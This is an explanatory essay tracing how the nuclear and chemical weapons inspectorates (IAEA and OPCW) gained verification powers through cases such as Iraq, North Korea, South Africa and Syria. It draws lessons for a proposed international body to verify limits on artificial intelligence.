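# How the nuclear and chemical weapons inspectorates gained new powers, and what that suggests for a global AI authority

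## What could the two agencies do when they were founded?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) send inspectors into states to check promises about nuclear material and chemical weapons. States founded both agencies with limited powers and later expanded them. The IAEA gained wider inspection rights in the 1990s, and the OPCW gained authority in 2018 to name those who carry out chemical attacks. People in research, industry and government now propose a similar body to check limits on artificial intelligence, and these two agencies offer some evidence of how its powers might change after it was founded.

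### Nuclear safeguards on request

The earliest plans for international control of nuclear energy went further than anything states later built. In 1946 a board of American consultants warned that inspections would not be enough if governments otherwise ran their nuclear programmes as they pleased. Diplomats at the United Nations then argued over where inspectors could go and what they could measure, until the Soviet Union became the second nuclear power in 1949 and the talks stopped (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026, *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*). The agency that states eventually created grew out of "Atoms for Peace", a 1953 speech by the American president Dwight Eisenhower. Seventy states signed its founding treaty, the Statute, on 26 October 1956 (Bechhoefer and Stein, 1957, *Atoms for Peace*), and the agency opened the following year.

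Under its Statute, the IAEA promotes peaceful nuclear energy and applies safeguards, which are checks that nuclear material and equipment do not serve a military purpose. In 1957 these checks covered only what the agency supplied or supervised, plus whatever states asked it to cover. Within those limits, however, inspectors were to have "access at all times to all places and data" and to anyone whose job involved the safeguarded items.

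The first case, in 1959, was a Japanese research reactor that ran on Canadian uranium supplied through the agency. Other agreements followed, each covering a particular reactor or shipment. A state could lawfully have one reactor under inspection and another a few kilometres away that inspectors had no right to see.

### All the material, at agreed points

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which took effect in 1970, closed that gap for most of the world. Members without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and agreed to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material in peaceful use. The treaty did not require the five recognised nuclear powers to accept safeguards, though each later volunteered some facilities for them.

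A committee open to every IAEA member worked out what inspectors would do. It met 82 times between June 1970 and March 1971, with nearly 50 states taking part, according to Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea (2020), in *The IAEA’s Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty’s Verification Mechanism*. The agency's governing board adopted the committee's text, which the IAEA published as *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States Required* (1972). Specialists call it INFCIRC/153, after its number in the agency's series of information circulars. The text is not binding by itself, but each state uses it as the model for negotiating its own comprehensive safeguards agreement.

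The system runs on bookkeeping. A state first sends the agency a report of all the nuclear material it must place under safeguards, due within 30 days of the end of the month in which its agreement takes effect. It also hands over design information for each facility. The agency uses the designs to mark out "material balance areas", zones small enough for someone to measure everything that goes in or out. The operator keeps a running tally for each zone and from time to time measures what is physically there. The difference between the two figures is the "material unaccounted for", or MUF:

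MUF = (opening stock + increases − decreases) − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 200 kg of plutonium, receives 60 kg and ships out 50 kg. The books should show 210 kg. If the operator measures 207 kg, 3 kg are unaccounted for, and the inspectors have to judge whether measurement error could explain the gap. They assess losses against a "significant quantity", the amount from which a state might be able to make one bomb, which is 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The agency aims to notice the loss of a significant quantity of separated plutonium or unirradiated highly enriched uranium within a month. For low-enriched uranium it allows a year, because a state would need longer to make it usable in a weapon.

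Seals and cameras supplement the accounting. They are needed because, as Carlson and colleagues point out, the largest plants for extracting plutonium from spent fuel process so much material in a year that accounting alone cannot detect the loss of one significant quantity.

Between 1957 and 1971, the agency extended its coverage from a few nuclear items to nearly all of them, but in exchange its very broad access became narrow. On a routine inspection, inspectors may go only to "strategic points", which are places chosen in advance where measurements are enough to follow the flow of material, and they may look at the accounting and operating records. The IAEA model text limits routine inspection of an ordinary power reactor to one sixth of a "man-year" annually, or 50 days' work by one inspector. The state can turn down individual inspectors, and mines and ore processing fall outside the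 system. The drafters were following the NPT, which calls for safeguards that do not hamper economic or technological development.

There was one exception. Besides routine inspections and "ad hoc" ones that mostly check the first report and international transfers, the model text has provided for special inspections since 1971. The agency may seek one when it considers the information from the state and from routine visits inadequate for its task, and it can ask to see places the state never declared. It needs the state's agreement, but if the state refuses, the agency's board can decide that access is "essential and urgent" and call on the state to grant it without delay.

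### Correct is not the same as complete

A state's declaration is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if the state has left nothing out. An auditor can confirm the stock figures for every warehouse on a company's list and still know nothing about a warehouse missing from the list.

Material accounting works well for checking that a state's declaration is correct, but poorly for checking that it is complete. The model text nonetheless gives the agency a "right and obligation" to ensure that safeguards cover all of a state's peaceful nuclear material, which Carlson and colleagues read as a responsibility for completeness from the beginning. In practice, the agency planned for one kind of cheating. It assumed that a state seeking a bomb would move material between secret and declared facilities, leaving a discrepancy for inspectors to find.

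A state might also build an entirely separate programme that never touched a declared plant. People at the time knew this but set it aside for three reasons. Inspectors had no technique for detecting such a programme. Searching for one also seemed politically hopeless, and one contemporary account dismissed the idea of "a kind of international police organization" whose inspectors would roam sovereign states looking for hidden sites. Finally, governments with intelligence services would presumably notice something and tell the agency. Each judgement was defensible in 1971, but Iraq's hidden programme, exposed twenty years later, showed how much the inspection system had depended on them.

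The OPCW has faced the same difficulty with chemical weapons. Syria declared its chemical arsenal after joining the OPCW in 2013. The news site SpaceWar reported that in 2026 an OPCW team, backed by the Syrian authorities, found dozens of undeclared munitions and thousands of pages of documents at sites missing from that declaration.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention

States signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993, so its negotiators knew about Iraq when they finished their work. The convention took effect in 1997. It bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons and obliges members to destroy any they hold. According to the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, it had 193 member states in December 2025, and the last declared stockpile had been destroyed by 2023.

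Here, too, the ordinary work starts with members declaring their weapons, their former weapons factories and the parts of their civilian chemical industry that handle chemicals of concern. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires systematic inspection and monitoring with on-site instruments wherever a member stores or destroys chemical weapons. Inspectors also visit declared industrial plants to check the declarations against the actual equipment.

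The negotiators created the challenge inspection to deal with suspicions about anything undeclared, and on paper it is much stronger than the IAEA's special inspection. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* lets any member demand an inspection of any location in another member's territory. The requesting state sends its demand, with the information behind its suspicion, to the OPCW's Executive Council and to the Director-General, who heads the permanent staff, or Secretariat. The suspected state may get as little as 12 hours' warning before the inspectors reach its border. It cannot lawfully refuse them, but it can insist on managed access, which protects secrets unrelated to chemical weapons while still letting the inspectors find out whether the suspicion is correct.

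The voting rule also favours inspection. A challenge inspection goes ahead unless, within 12 hours, three quarters of all Council members (31 of 41) vote to stop it because the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the decision. Afterwards, every member state receives the inspectors' report, and the Council considers whether the accused broke the rules and whether the accuser abused them. An accuser found to have abused them may have to pay part of the cost of the inspection.

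No member state has publicly requested a challenge inspection since the Convention took effect.

Governments have suspected members of the Chemical Weapons Convention of violating it. The United States, Israel and several Western allies believe that Iran, a member, has long run an illicit chemical weapons programme, according to *Countering Iran’s Covert Chemical Weapons Program* (2026), a memo from the Washington think tank FDD. In April 2018 a US-led coalition bombed sites in Syria a week after a chemical attack on the town of Douma. A law journal article, *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019), argues that the coalition should have asked for an inspection instead.

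Members may have avoided challenge inspections partly because they had gentler options. Ralf Trapp, a chemist who advised the negotiators and then spent 13 years at the OPCW, describes several in *Compliance Management under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019): informal requests for clarification, visits by technical experts, and Council decisions that set a state specific targets. He writes that these methods worked well until the war in Syria. The design of the challenge inspection probably discourages its use as well. Only a government can start one, so some government has to make the accusation openly and show at least part of its evidence. If the inspectors then find nothing, the accused state can cite their report against any later critic. The OPCW's Secretariat cannot start a challenge inspection itself, whereas the IAEA's staff can at least raise the need for a special inspection.

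The Convention also provides for investigations of alleged use, which can begin with a challenge request or with a request for assistance from a state that reports being attacked. Inspectors then try to establish whether someone used a chemical weapon. No article expressly lists attribution, meaning identifying who used the weapon, among the Secretariat's standing tasks, and members argued over that omission in 2018.

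### Who decides, and by what majority

In both organisations, inspectors gather facts and governments judge them. Each has an assembly of all its members and a smaller executive body that handles ongoing cases.

| | IAEA | OPCW |
|---|---|---|
| Executive body | Board of Governors, 35 states | Executive Council, 41 states |
| Its usual majority on matters of substance | More than half of those present and voting | Two thirds of all members (28 votes) |
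| Assembly of all members | General Conference | Conference of the States Parties |
| Its usual majority on matters of substance | More than half of those present and voting | Consensus if possible; otherwise two thirds of those present and voting |
| Access to undeclared places | Special inspection, with the state's agreement or after a Board demand | Challenge inspection, at another member's request |
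| Who can take a case to the Security Council | The Board | The Council or the Conference |

In practice, the voting rules differ much more than the fractions suggest. The IAEA Board needs 24 of its 35 members present, and if all 24 vote, 13 can carry a decision, except on the budget, which requires two thirds. In the OPCW's Council, a measure needs 28 votes however many members attend, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. In the OPCW's Conference, abstentions are not counted. A proposal that would fail in the Council can therefore pass in the Conference without any government changing its position.

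If members of the Conference cannot agree, the chair postpones the vote for 24 hours and tries again for consensus. The Council has no such pause because, according to legal commentators quoted by Trapp, possible violations call for quick decisions, and a search for consensus could let a few states block them. Trapp also finds the Convention vague on who finally decides whether a state has broken it. Some negotiators wanted the Council to decide, while others insisted that each government should judge for itself.

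Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article VIII The Organization*, the Conference may take decisions on any matter within the Convention's scope, including the powers of the Secretariat, and the Secretariat must carry out functions that the Conference or the Council delegates to it. Members could therefore give the Secretariat new work without a treaty amendment, which a single vote against can block. There may be limits on how much they can delegate this way.

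Neither agency can do much to punish a violator. The IAEA Board can cut off nuclear assistance and ask for supplied material back, and the General Conference can suspend a persistent offender's membership rights. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article XII Measures to Redress a Situation and to Ensure Compliance*, the OPCW's Conference can restrict a member's rights or recommend that other members act together against it. Both agencies leave heavier penalties to the UN Security Council.

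The two agencies have different rules for referring cases to the UN. When the IAEA's inspectors report non-compliance and the Board agrees, the Statute requires the Board to inform the Security Council and the General Assembly. The 1971 model text set a lower threshold by also letting the Board report a state when the agency is "not able to verify" that no material has been diverted, so inspectors do not have to prove that missing plutonium went into a bomb. At the OPCW, referral depends on how serious the case is. The Executive Council refers matters of "particular gravity and urgency" to the same two UN bodies, and the Conference refers those of "particular gravity". The Security Council can then impose sanctions or authorise force, unless one of its five permanent members vetoes the measure.

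## What did Iraq reveal in 1991, and what could be fixed without a new treaty?

Iraq had joined the NPT two decades before the 1991 Gulf War and had an ordinary safeguards agreement with the IAEA. Twice a year, inspectors visited the Al Tuwaitha research centre outside Baghdad, where Iraq had declared two research reactors and a small fuel laboratory. The areas they inspected took up little more than a quarter of the site, according to *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992), a first-hand account by the leader of a later inspection team. Newspapers had speculated for years about the rest of the site, but the agency had no firm information.

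### Inspections as a condition of the ceasefire

Inspectors saw the rest of Tuwaitha only after a US-led coalition had driven Iraqi forces out of Kuwait. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 687* (1991) then set the terms of a formal ceasefire. Iraq had 15 days to declare any material or facilities it could use for nuclear weapons. It had to hand its weapons-usable material to the IAEA, admit inspectors at once and accept the destruction of its weapons-related equipment. Inspectors could visit the places on Iraq's list and any others that the Special Commission, a new UN body, added. A ban on Iraq's exports was to last until the Council agreed that Iraq had complied. Cuba cast the only vote against the resolution, and Ecuador and Yemen abstained, according to UN Security Council records. Iraq accepted the terms on 6 April 1991.

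These powers came from the Security Council, not from the NPT or Iraq's safeguards agreement. Jacques Baute, who later ran the IAEA's Iraq office, asked whether a verification body could "dream of better conditions" (Baute (2004), in *Timeline Iraq*). No state had ever accepted such terms voluntarily, and the IAEA could not impose them on other states.

The IAEA had also worked to get the job, as Demetrius Perricos, who led the first inspection, recounts in *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, an oral history from PNNL, an American national laboratory. While American officials were drafting the resolution, the IAEA's Director General, Hans Blix, sent Perricos and the agency's legal director, Mohamed ElBaradei, to New York to protect its rights. They secured a guarantee that the IAEA would handle the nuclear inspections itself.

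The first team, of 35 people, arrived on 14 May and found Tuwaitha in ruins after the coalition's bombing. One group looked for the reactor fuel that had been under safeguards before the war. Iraqi staff helped, and showed the inspectors pits in farmland where they had buried irradiated fuel at the height of the air raids. The other group, searching for a secret programme, found stripped buildings, burned records and signs that someone had damaged some of the buildings further after the bombing. At Tarmiya, which Iraq described as a transformer factory, the inspectors noticed that the electricity supply was larger than such a factory would need.

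Soon after they left, reconnaissance photographs showed that Iraqis had dug up some large discs near Tuwaitha and taken them away. These were magnets for electromagnetic isotope separation, which enriches uranium by bending beams of charged atoms so that the lighter ones separate from the heavier. The United States had used this method in the Second World War and then abandoned it for a different process.

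A second team went to look for the magnets in late June. Guards kept it out of a military camp for three days, and by then the equipment was gone. The team then arrived unannounced at another camp. While officials argued with them at the gate, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by a back exit. Two others drove after it and found nearly a hundred heavy vehicles loaded with enrichment equipment.

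On 7 July Iraq admitted that it had worked on three methods of enriching uranium. It also revealed nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported. In September a sixth inspection team took documents from two buildings in central Baghdad. The team refused to give the documents back, so Iraqi officials held the inspectors in a car park for three days and nights. The documents included a progress report on the design of an implosion bomb, in which conventional explosives squeeze the nuclear core.

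Two methods from these months later became central to the agency's work. The first was environmental sampling, which only national intelligence services had used before. Inspectors wiped surfaces so that laboratories could analyse the particles one by one for traces of nuclear work. The agency also made its first substantial use of intelligence from member states, which led the sixth team to the documents. This intelligence was not always right. Before the first team left Vienna, officials briefed it to look for centrifuge enrichment at Tarmiya. They had the right site but the wrong enrichment method. Working closely with intelligence services also left the Iraq inspections open to misuse for spying.

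Even with unconditional access, the agency needed years to get the full story. The Security Council had allowed 45 days for destroying or removing the prohibited items, but according to Baute that work in practice ended in early 1994. Iraq did not describe its attempt to recover highly enriched uranium from reactor fuel until August 1995, when Hussein Kamel, who had supervised its weapons programmes, left the country and the government expected him to talk.

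### How the programme had stayed hidden

Iraq broke its safeguards agreement by hiding nuclear material, the first violation of such an agreement to reach the Security Council. But inspectors had no routine access to many of the places where Iraq's nuclear programme grew, and Iraq did not have to tell them about much of the work. The fullest account of these gaps is Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues (2010), *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*, a history funded by the US Department of Energy.

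The most embarrassing gap was at Tuwaitha itself, where routine visits were limited to strategic points in the three declared facilities. In other buildings on the same site, Iraqi scientists separated plutonium from uranium they had secretly irradiated, tested enrichment equipment, and worked on a neutron initiator, the part that starts the chain reaction in a bomb. Thorne records that the plutonium came to six grams, a tiny fraction of a significant quantity. The larger plants were at undeclared sites elsewhere in Iraq.

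Another gap was that full accounting starts only when uranium is pure enough to be made into fuel or enriched. Iraq produced more than 100 tons of ore concentrate at Al Qaim, near the Syrian border, and fed it to a secret conversion plant. Because the concentrate was not pure enough for full accounting, the agency received no information on where Iraq was producing it or how much.

Iraq also did not have to report equipment. Factories that make magnets or centrifuge rotors contain no nuclear material, so they fell outside the agreement, although such specialised work would have been a strong sign of a hidden programme. Iraq bought much of what it needed abroad, including high-voltage power supplies and centrifuge parts, and the sellers did not have to tell the IAEA either. Exporting states could assume that such equipment would end up under safeguards because Iraq had promised this when it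 joined the NPT, so the rules relied on the same promise that inspectors were supposed to check.

The timing rule for new facilities was just as lenient. A state had to send the agency a facility's design at least 180 days before nuclear material arrived. In 1991 Iraq was far along in building three large sites, for enrichment, centrifuge production and weapons work, but it had not yet brought in any nuclear material, so it had no firm obligation to report them. A state could finish an entire enrichment plant in secret without breaking this rule, as long as it then sent the design 180 days before bringing in nuclear material.

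Finally, the agency had no systematic way of using outside information. It did not regularly study published sources, and governments did not always pass on what they knew. In the year before the war, several states were tracking and blocking Iraq's purchases for its centrifuge programme, yet none gave the agency evidence. Rosenthal and colleagues suggest that one reason was that the evidence did not point to a particular site for inspectors to visit.

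Baute argues that with the powers the agency gained later, inspectors would have stopped Iraq from hiding most of its work at Tuwaitha. That is plausible, since they were already visiting the site. It is less clear that those powers would have exposed Tarmiya earlier. At least one government suspected the site before the war, but Rosenthal and colleagues doubt that the agency could have followed up a tip, because a special inspection would have required much stronger evidence.

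### What the Board changed in 1992 and 1993

States had discussed stronger safeguards before anyone knew about the Iraqi programme. At an NPT review conference in 1990, they drafted recommendations but did not formally adopt them. Mayhew's *Proactive or Reactive* nevertheless classes the 1990s reforms as a reaction to Iraq, and their pace supports that view. The IAEA's Secretariat sent the Board its first proposals in autumn 1991, and by February 1992 the Board had approved two changes.

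The Secretariat began with powers it believed the agency already had. In February 1992 the Board reaffirmed the agency's right to make special inspections, but added that they "should only occur on rare occasions". Rosenthal and colleagues find the phrase ambiguous. Members may have expected few violations, or they may have wanted the agency to treat special inspections as a last resort even when it suspected a violation.

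The use of intelligence was more contentious. Blix wanted to consider published sources, export data and whatever governments had collected by their own means, and to set up a small unit to assess it all. Some Board members strongly supported this and others opposed it, so the final text did not mention outside information. Germany and Belgium complained as soon as the Board had adopted the text. The German representative insisted that the Director General could and should use all available information, "regardless of its source".

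The Board also changed the timing rule, which required no new treaty because the 180-day limit was in the Subsidiary Arrangements, the detailed working rules attached to each safeguards agreement, not in the 1971 model text. The Board called on states to inform the agency as soon as they decided to build or modify a facility, and to supply a completed questionnaire at least 180 days before construction began. India and Zaire said that such early information would be trivial and costly to collect. Each state still had to adapt its own arrangements, so the decision did not bind all of them at once.

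The original plan shrank most in its requirements for reporting trade and production. In January 1992 the Secretariat proposed that states report their exports, imports and production of nuclear material, including early-stage uranium, and of sensitive equipment. Inspectors would check that imported equipment had reached a declared facility and stayed in use there. Board members objected to the cost and doubted the checks were feasible. Japan said the equipment proposals went beyond the 1971 framework, and Mexico did not want to endorse a list of items drawn up by a small group of exporting countries.

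In February 1993 the Board accepted a voluntary scheme for reporting exports and imports of nuclear material and exports of listed equipment. Reports on production and on equipment imports had been dropped from the proposal, along with routine checks. Several members objected to the name "universal reporting system", and the Board settled on "reporting scheme". An exporter could now alert the agency to a sale of centrifuge parts, but the scheme would not reveal a state that made the parts in its own factories.

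The same month, Blix suggested borrowing from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which states had just signed. His ideas included wider access to places and records, easier sampling and automatic multiple-entry visas for inspectors. Developing countries generally opposed them, and the Board took no decision. When the agency's safeguards advisers pressed for similar measures that spring, India warned that inspectors would become "police on the prowl". In 1995, however, the Board accepted environmental sampling wherever inspectors already had access.

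### North Korea refuses

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but brought its safeguards agreement into force only in April 1992. The next month it declared its nuclear material and several facilities at Yongbyon, including a small reactor and a nearly finished plant for extracting plutonium from spent fuel. It told the agency that it had extracted plutonium there only once, in 1990, when it recovered less than 100 grams from damaged fuel rods.

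Inspectors sampled the plutonium and the radioactive waste left from extracting it. Both carry traces of the fuel's history in the reactor, so plutonium and waste from the same fuel should match. By July 1992 it was clear that they did not. In a Security Council briefing published by the IAEA (1993), Blix compared them to "two gloves which don't match" and said that there should be two more gloves somewhere. The mismatch suggested that North Korea had plutonium it had not declared and waste that inspectors had not seen. The analysis also suggested several rounds of extraction instead of one, but it could not show whether the missing plutonium came to grams or kilograms.

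The agency therefore wanted to find the waste, which is much harder to hide. A few kilograms of plutonium take up no more room than a fist, but by Blix's figures every kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. American satellite images pointed to two places at Yongbyon. One was a building that agency officials had visited in September 1992 and taken for a single-storey military store. Images taken during its construction showed a lower floor, which landscaping had since hidden. The other looked like a waste site, and images from that autumn showed workers covering it with earth and planting trees on it. Its layout resembled that of the waste site at Tuwaitha, which inspectors now knew well.

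Blix first asked for an informal visit, hoping that North Korea would find this easier to accept. North Korea refused, saying that the sites were military and unrelated to its nuclear programme, and objected to the agency's use of information from a third party. The agency replied that its own samples had raised the doubts, so it could not ignore what it had learned about the two sites. The chronology in the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) supports the agency's account, since the discrepancies had appeared months before the dispute over the images.

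On 9 February 1993 Blix formally requested a special inspection. The agency had carried out only one before, in Romania, where the government had asked for it to clear up activities under its predecessor, and had never demanded one at an undeclared site. Later that month the Board met in closed session to see the satellite pictures, which left it "stunned to silence", according to Rosenthal and colleagues. The Board had been unable to agree on a single line about outside information a year earlier, but on 25 February it declared access "essential and urgent" without a vote and gave Blix a month to report back.

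On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT. The Board repeated its demand on 18 March, and on 1 April it found North Korea in non-compliance. It also found that the agency was "not able to verify" that no material had gone into weapons, and it reported both findings to the Security Council. On 11 May the Council called on North Korea to comply, as the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* records, but did not impose sanctions. China and Pakistan abstained. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June but still did not let the inspectors into the two sites.

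The agency lost another source of evidence in May 1994, when North Korea unloaded the reactor's fuel so hastily that inspectors could no longer establish whether it was the original core, according to the Nautilus Institute's *DPRK Briefing Book*. If it was not, the earlier fuel could have yielded far more plutonium. The United States eventually negotiated a freeze of the Yongbyon facilities, which the IAEA supervised.

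Rosenthal and colleagues conclude that the agency did its part by detecting, investigating and reporting the discrepancies. That is fair, but detection was relatively easy in this case because the suspect sites lay in or beside a nuclear centre that inspectors were already visiting, and a government with satellites had pictures of them. The refusal showed that the agency's strongest existing power still depended on the state's cooperation or on pressure from the Security Council. Blix told the Council in April 1993 that where states resisted the agency's rights, it needed the Council's backing.

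### South Africa opens up

South Africa joined the NPT in 1991. Like North Korea, it had run nuclear plants for years without safeguards. The IAEA's General Conference asked Blix to check that South Africa's declaration was complete. The declaration did not mention a weapons programme, and arguably did not have to if South Africa no longer had any weapons or undeclared material.

Inspectors nonetheless found clues, including a nuclear test shaft in the Kalahari Desert, hidden under a concrete pad used for vehicle maintenance, and an abandoned nuclear facility just outside the fence of the Pelindaba research site. Some inventory figures also did not add up. The agency pressed for explanations. In 1993 South Africa disclosed that it had built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them, and it asked the IAEA to verify this.

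South Africa then let inspectors go to any relevant place and interview former managers and workers, and the agency added weapons specialists to its team. The inspectors found no sign that the inventory was incomplete. South Africa's openness was voluntary, but it made the full disclosure only after the agency had asked awkward questions. It had also already given up its weapons, so it stood to gain from being believed.

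South Africa and North Korea had the same type of safeguards agreement. South Africa gave inspectors much more access than the agreement required, while North Korea refused an inspection that the agreement provided for. Inspectors had wide access in Iraq because the Security Council had imposed it.

### Did the agency already have the authority?

These cases left open the legal question of whether the agency's responsibility for completeness gave it the powers needed to look for material that a state had hidden.

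The second volume of the American history (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010) traces the argument. In February 1995 the Secretariat set out two possible readings of the agency's powers. On the broad reading, an agency with a duty to verify that nothing is missing must also have the means to do it. On the narrow reading, the agency may well have that duty, but it can use only the powers that states have expressly granted. Spain leaned towards the broad reading and suggested that the Board or the General Conference could issue a declaration interpreting the agreements. Egypt preferred the narrow reading. France, speaking for the European Union, said that measures going beyond the agreements would need each state's explicit consent.

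The Secretariat was cautious, pointing out that each safeguards agreement is a contract between the agency and one state, so the agency could not decide alone what it meant. States could voluntarily allow extra measures, but they could also withdraw their permission. The United States supported adding new legal authority, partly because this would avoid having to settle the exact limits of the agency's existing authority.

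Lawyers were still arguing about this two decades later. Arms Control Law's blog post *Additional Protocol Negotiating History* (2014) cites this record to support the narrow reading, against Laura Rockwood, formerly the IAEA's chief safeguards lawyer. The record supports the post on many of the specific tools, since nothing in the 1971 text obliges a state to report a magnet factory. It gives much weaker support to the claim that the agency had no authority to look for undeclared material. The Board reaffirmed the right to make special inspections in 1992. A year later it demanded one at two undeclared sites, and no member called for a vote.

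States eventually preferred a new agreement to a ruling on the old ones. That agreement, the Additional Protocol of 1997, binds only the states that accept it. They must tell the agency more about their nuclear work, including research and exports of sensitive equipment. Inspectors can also ask to visit more places at short notice, including some that the state never declared, to settle questions about its declarations.

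## Where have the nuclear inspectors' new powers worked, and where have states refused them?

Australia brought the first Additional Protocol into force in December 1997, according to the IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* (2024). Fewer than 40 states had one in force at the end of 2003. Most European Union members joined on the same day, 30 April 2004, because they had negotiated a single protocol that all of them had to ratify before it took effect. The total was about 100 by the end of 2010 and has grown by two or three a year since then.

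As of June 2026, 140 states have both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and a Protocol in force. EEAS's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)* (2026), a statement from the EU's diplomatic service, lists 138 such states at the end of 2025 and two more since, Guinea and Somalia. The total leaves out the five recognised nuclear powers and India, which have their own protocols. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* counts 188 states without nuclear weapons, so about three quarters of them now have a Protocol.

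Most of the others have little or no nuclear industry, but a few have more. Brazil enriches uranium and is developing a nuclear-powered submarine. According to the Japanese website Hiroshima for Peace, it opposes making a voluntary measure the standard for everyone. Brazil's 2008 defence strategy ruled out new restrictions until the nuclear powers made progress on disarmament. Brazilian officials also point to the inspection agency they already run jointly with Argentina, another holdout. Egypt has said it will not sign while Israel stays outside the NPT. In 2024 Saudi Arabia, which plans to build nuclear power plants, gave up an exemption from most routine checks, but it has not accepted a Protocol. Algeria signed one in 2018 but had still not brought it into force at the end of 2024.

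The states that refuse the Additional Protocol are right that the NPT does not mention it. A draft text from the treaty's 2022 review conference called it "the sovereign decision of any State" to accept a protocol, though a protocol is binding once in force. Russia blocked the text over its references to Ukraine, so the conference ended without adopting it. The EU nonetheless describes a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol together as "the current verification standard".

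### What the agency can conclude

Each year the IAEA's Secretariat draws a conclusion about every state under safeguards. If a state has only a comprehensive agreement, the agency can conclude at most that the material the state *declared* stayed in peaceful use. If the state also has a Protocol, the agency can go on to look for signs of undeclared work. If it completes that evaluation and finds none, it concludes that *all* the state's nuclear material stayed in peaceful use, which specialists call the broader conclusion. This means that inspectors found no sign of a hidden plant after looking with better tools, though the state could still have one.

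For 2024, the IAEA drew the broader conclusion for 75 states, including Morocco for the first time, according to Energy Jobline's *IAEA Applied Safeguards for 190 States* (2025), a reprint of the agency's release. It was still evaluating another 61 states with a Protocol and could vouch only for their declared material. It reached the same limited conclusion for 31 states without a Protocol. It drew no conclusion for the 15 states that still had the original version of the small quantities protocol, an exemption for states with very little nuclear material.

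A state that accepts a Protocol does not immediately receive the stronger finding, called the broader conclusion, and can lose it through no fault of its own. Ukraine did not receive it for 2025 because the war kept inspectors from verifying some of its nuclear material, though they had seen nothing there to suggest a weapons effort.

The Protocol has also brought out work that ordinary safeguards had missed. It required South Korea to describe its research in a new way, and in 2004, while preparing its first declaration, the government disclosed experiments that it should have reported when they took place. Its scientists had used lasers to enrich about 0.2 grams of uranium in 2000, some of it to 77%, and had extracted less than a gram of plutonium in the early 1980s. These amounts were far too small for a weapon, and the Board expressed concern without finding South Korea in non-compliance.

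### Judging the state as a whole

Under the older system, the type of facility largely determined the checks. Two similar reactors received similar visits, even if only one was in a country that could enrich uranium or had ever hidden anything. Countries with big civil nuclear industries, such as Japan, Canada and Germany, took up a large share of the inspectors' time.

In the early 2000s the Secretariat began to plan inspections differently for states that had received the broader conclusion. Its analysts use everything the agency knows about a state, from declarations and inspection results to satellite images and trade data, to work out the routes by which it could obtain material for a bomb. The state might take spent fuel from a declared reactor and extract the plutonium in a hidden plant, or feed undeclared uranium into secret centrifuges. For each route, the analysts estimate how long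 the state would need, decide which steps inspectors must be able to detect, and choose where to inspect and how often. The agency calls this the state-level concept. It has usually meant fewer routine visits in states with the broader conclusion, which saves money.

By 2012 the Secretariat was using such plans for more than 50 states and intended to write them for all the others, including those without a Protocol. Russia objected that member states had never approved the change. It also argued that judging a whole state would be less objective than measuring material, and that the agency might come to rely on intelligence from the state's rivals. Argentina, Brazil, Iran and other states had similar worries. States without a Protocol also had reason to worry that the agency might start to expect information from them that only the Protocol requires.

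Supporters, including the United States and EU members, replied that the 1971 model text already covered the idea. The text makes the agency responsible for completeness and lists the features of a state's nuclear industry among the things to consider when planning inspections.

In September 2012 the General Conference asked the Director General, by then Yukiya Amano, to explain the concept to the Board. His first paper, in August 2013, did not satisfy the critics. A year later, after many rounds of consultation, the Secretariat issued a much longer one, in which it promised that the concept would give the agency no new rights and states no new obligations. It also listed the six factors that would shape each plan, which included the state's type of safeguards agreement, technical capabilities and cooperation with inspectors, but not its politics.

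The Board "took note" of this second paper in September 2014, which was less than approval but allowed the Secretariat to carry on. In effect, the Secretariat could change how it planned inspections but not what a state had to permit. Russia's complaint about procedure was fair, because the Secretariat had used the method for years before explaining it fully. The fear that the concept would impose the Protocol on states that had not accepted it seems less well founded, because better planning may show inspectors where to look in those states but gives them no right to go there.

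### Syria's destroyed reactor

Syria had no Additional Protocol in September 2007, when Israel bombed a building near Deir al-Zor, in the country's east. Israel later said the building had been a secret reactor close to completion. Neither Israel nor the United States had shared its evidence with the IAEA beforehand, and the agency received the American material only in April 2008.

Syria let inspectors visit the site once, in June 2008. By then it had cleared away the ruins and put up a new building, but the inspectors' samples still contained particles of processed uranium. Syria maintained that the original building had been military and that the uranium had come from Israeli missiles, which the agency thought unlikely. Syria refused a second visit and did not let inspectors into three other places that seemed connected with the site.

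Special inspections existed for disputes like this one, and in 2010 American officials publicly raised the possibility of one. Amano never requested it. The agency gave no formal explanation, but there were several reasons to hold back. North Korea had answered the 1993 demand by announcing that it would leave the NPT, and Syria was likely to refuse too. The Board was also much more divided than in 1993. Syria had already had years to remove evidence, so inspectors who got in might have found little, and Syria could then have presented that as proof of innocence.

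Amano instead asked the Board to judge the case on the evidence the agency already had. In May 2011 he reported that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared. The next month the Board voted 17 to 6, with 11 abstentions, to find Syria in non-compliance and report it to the Security Council. Russia and China had voted against, and the Council did nothing.

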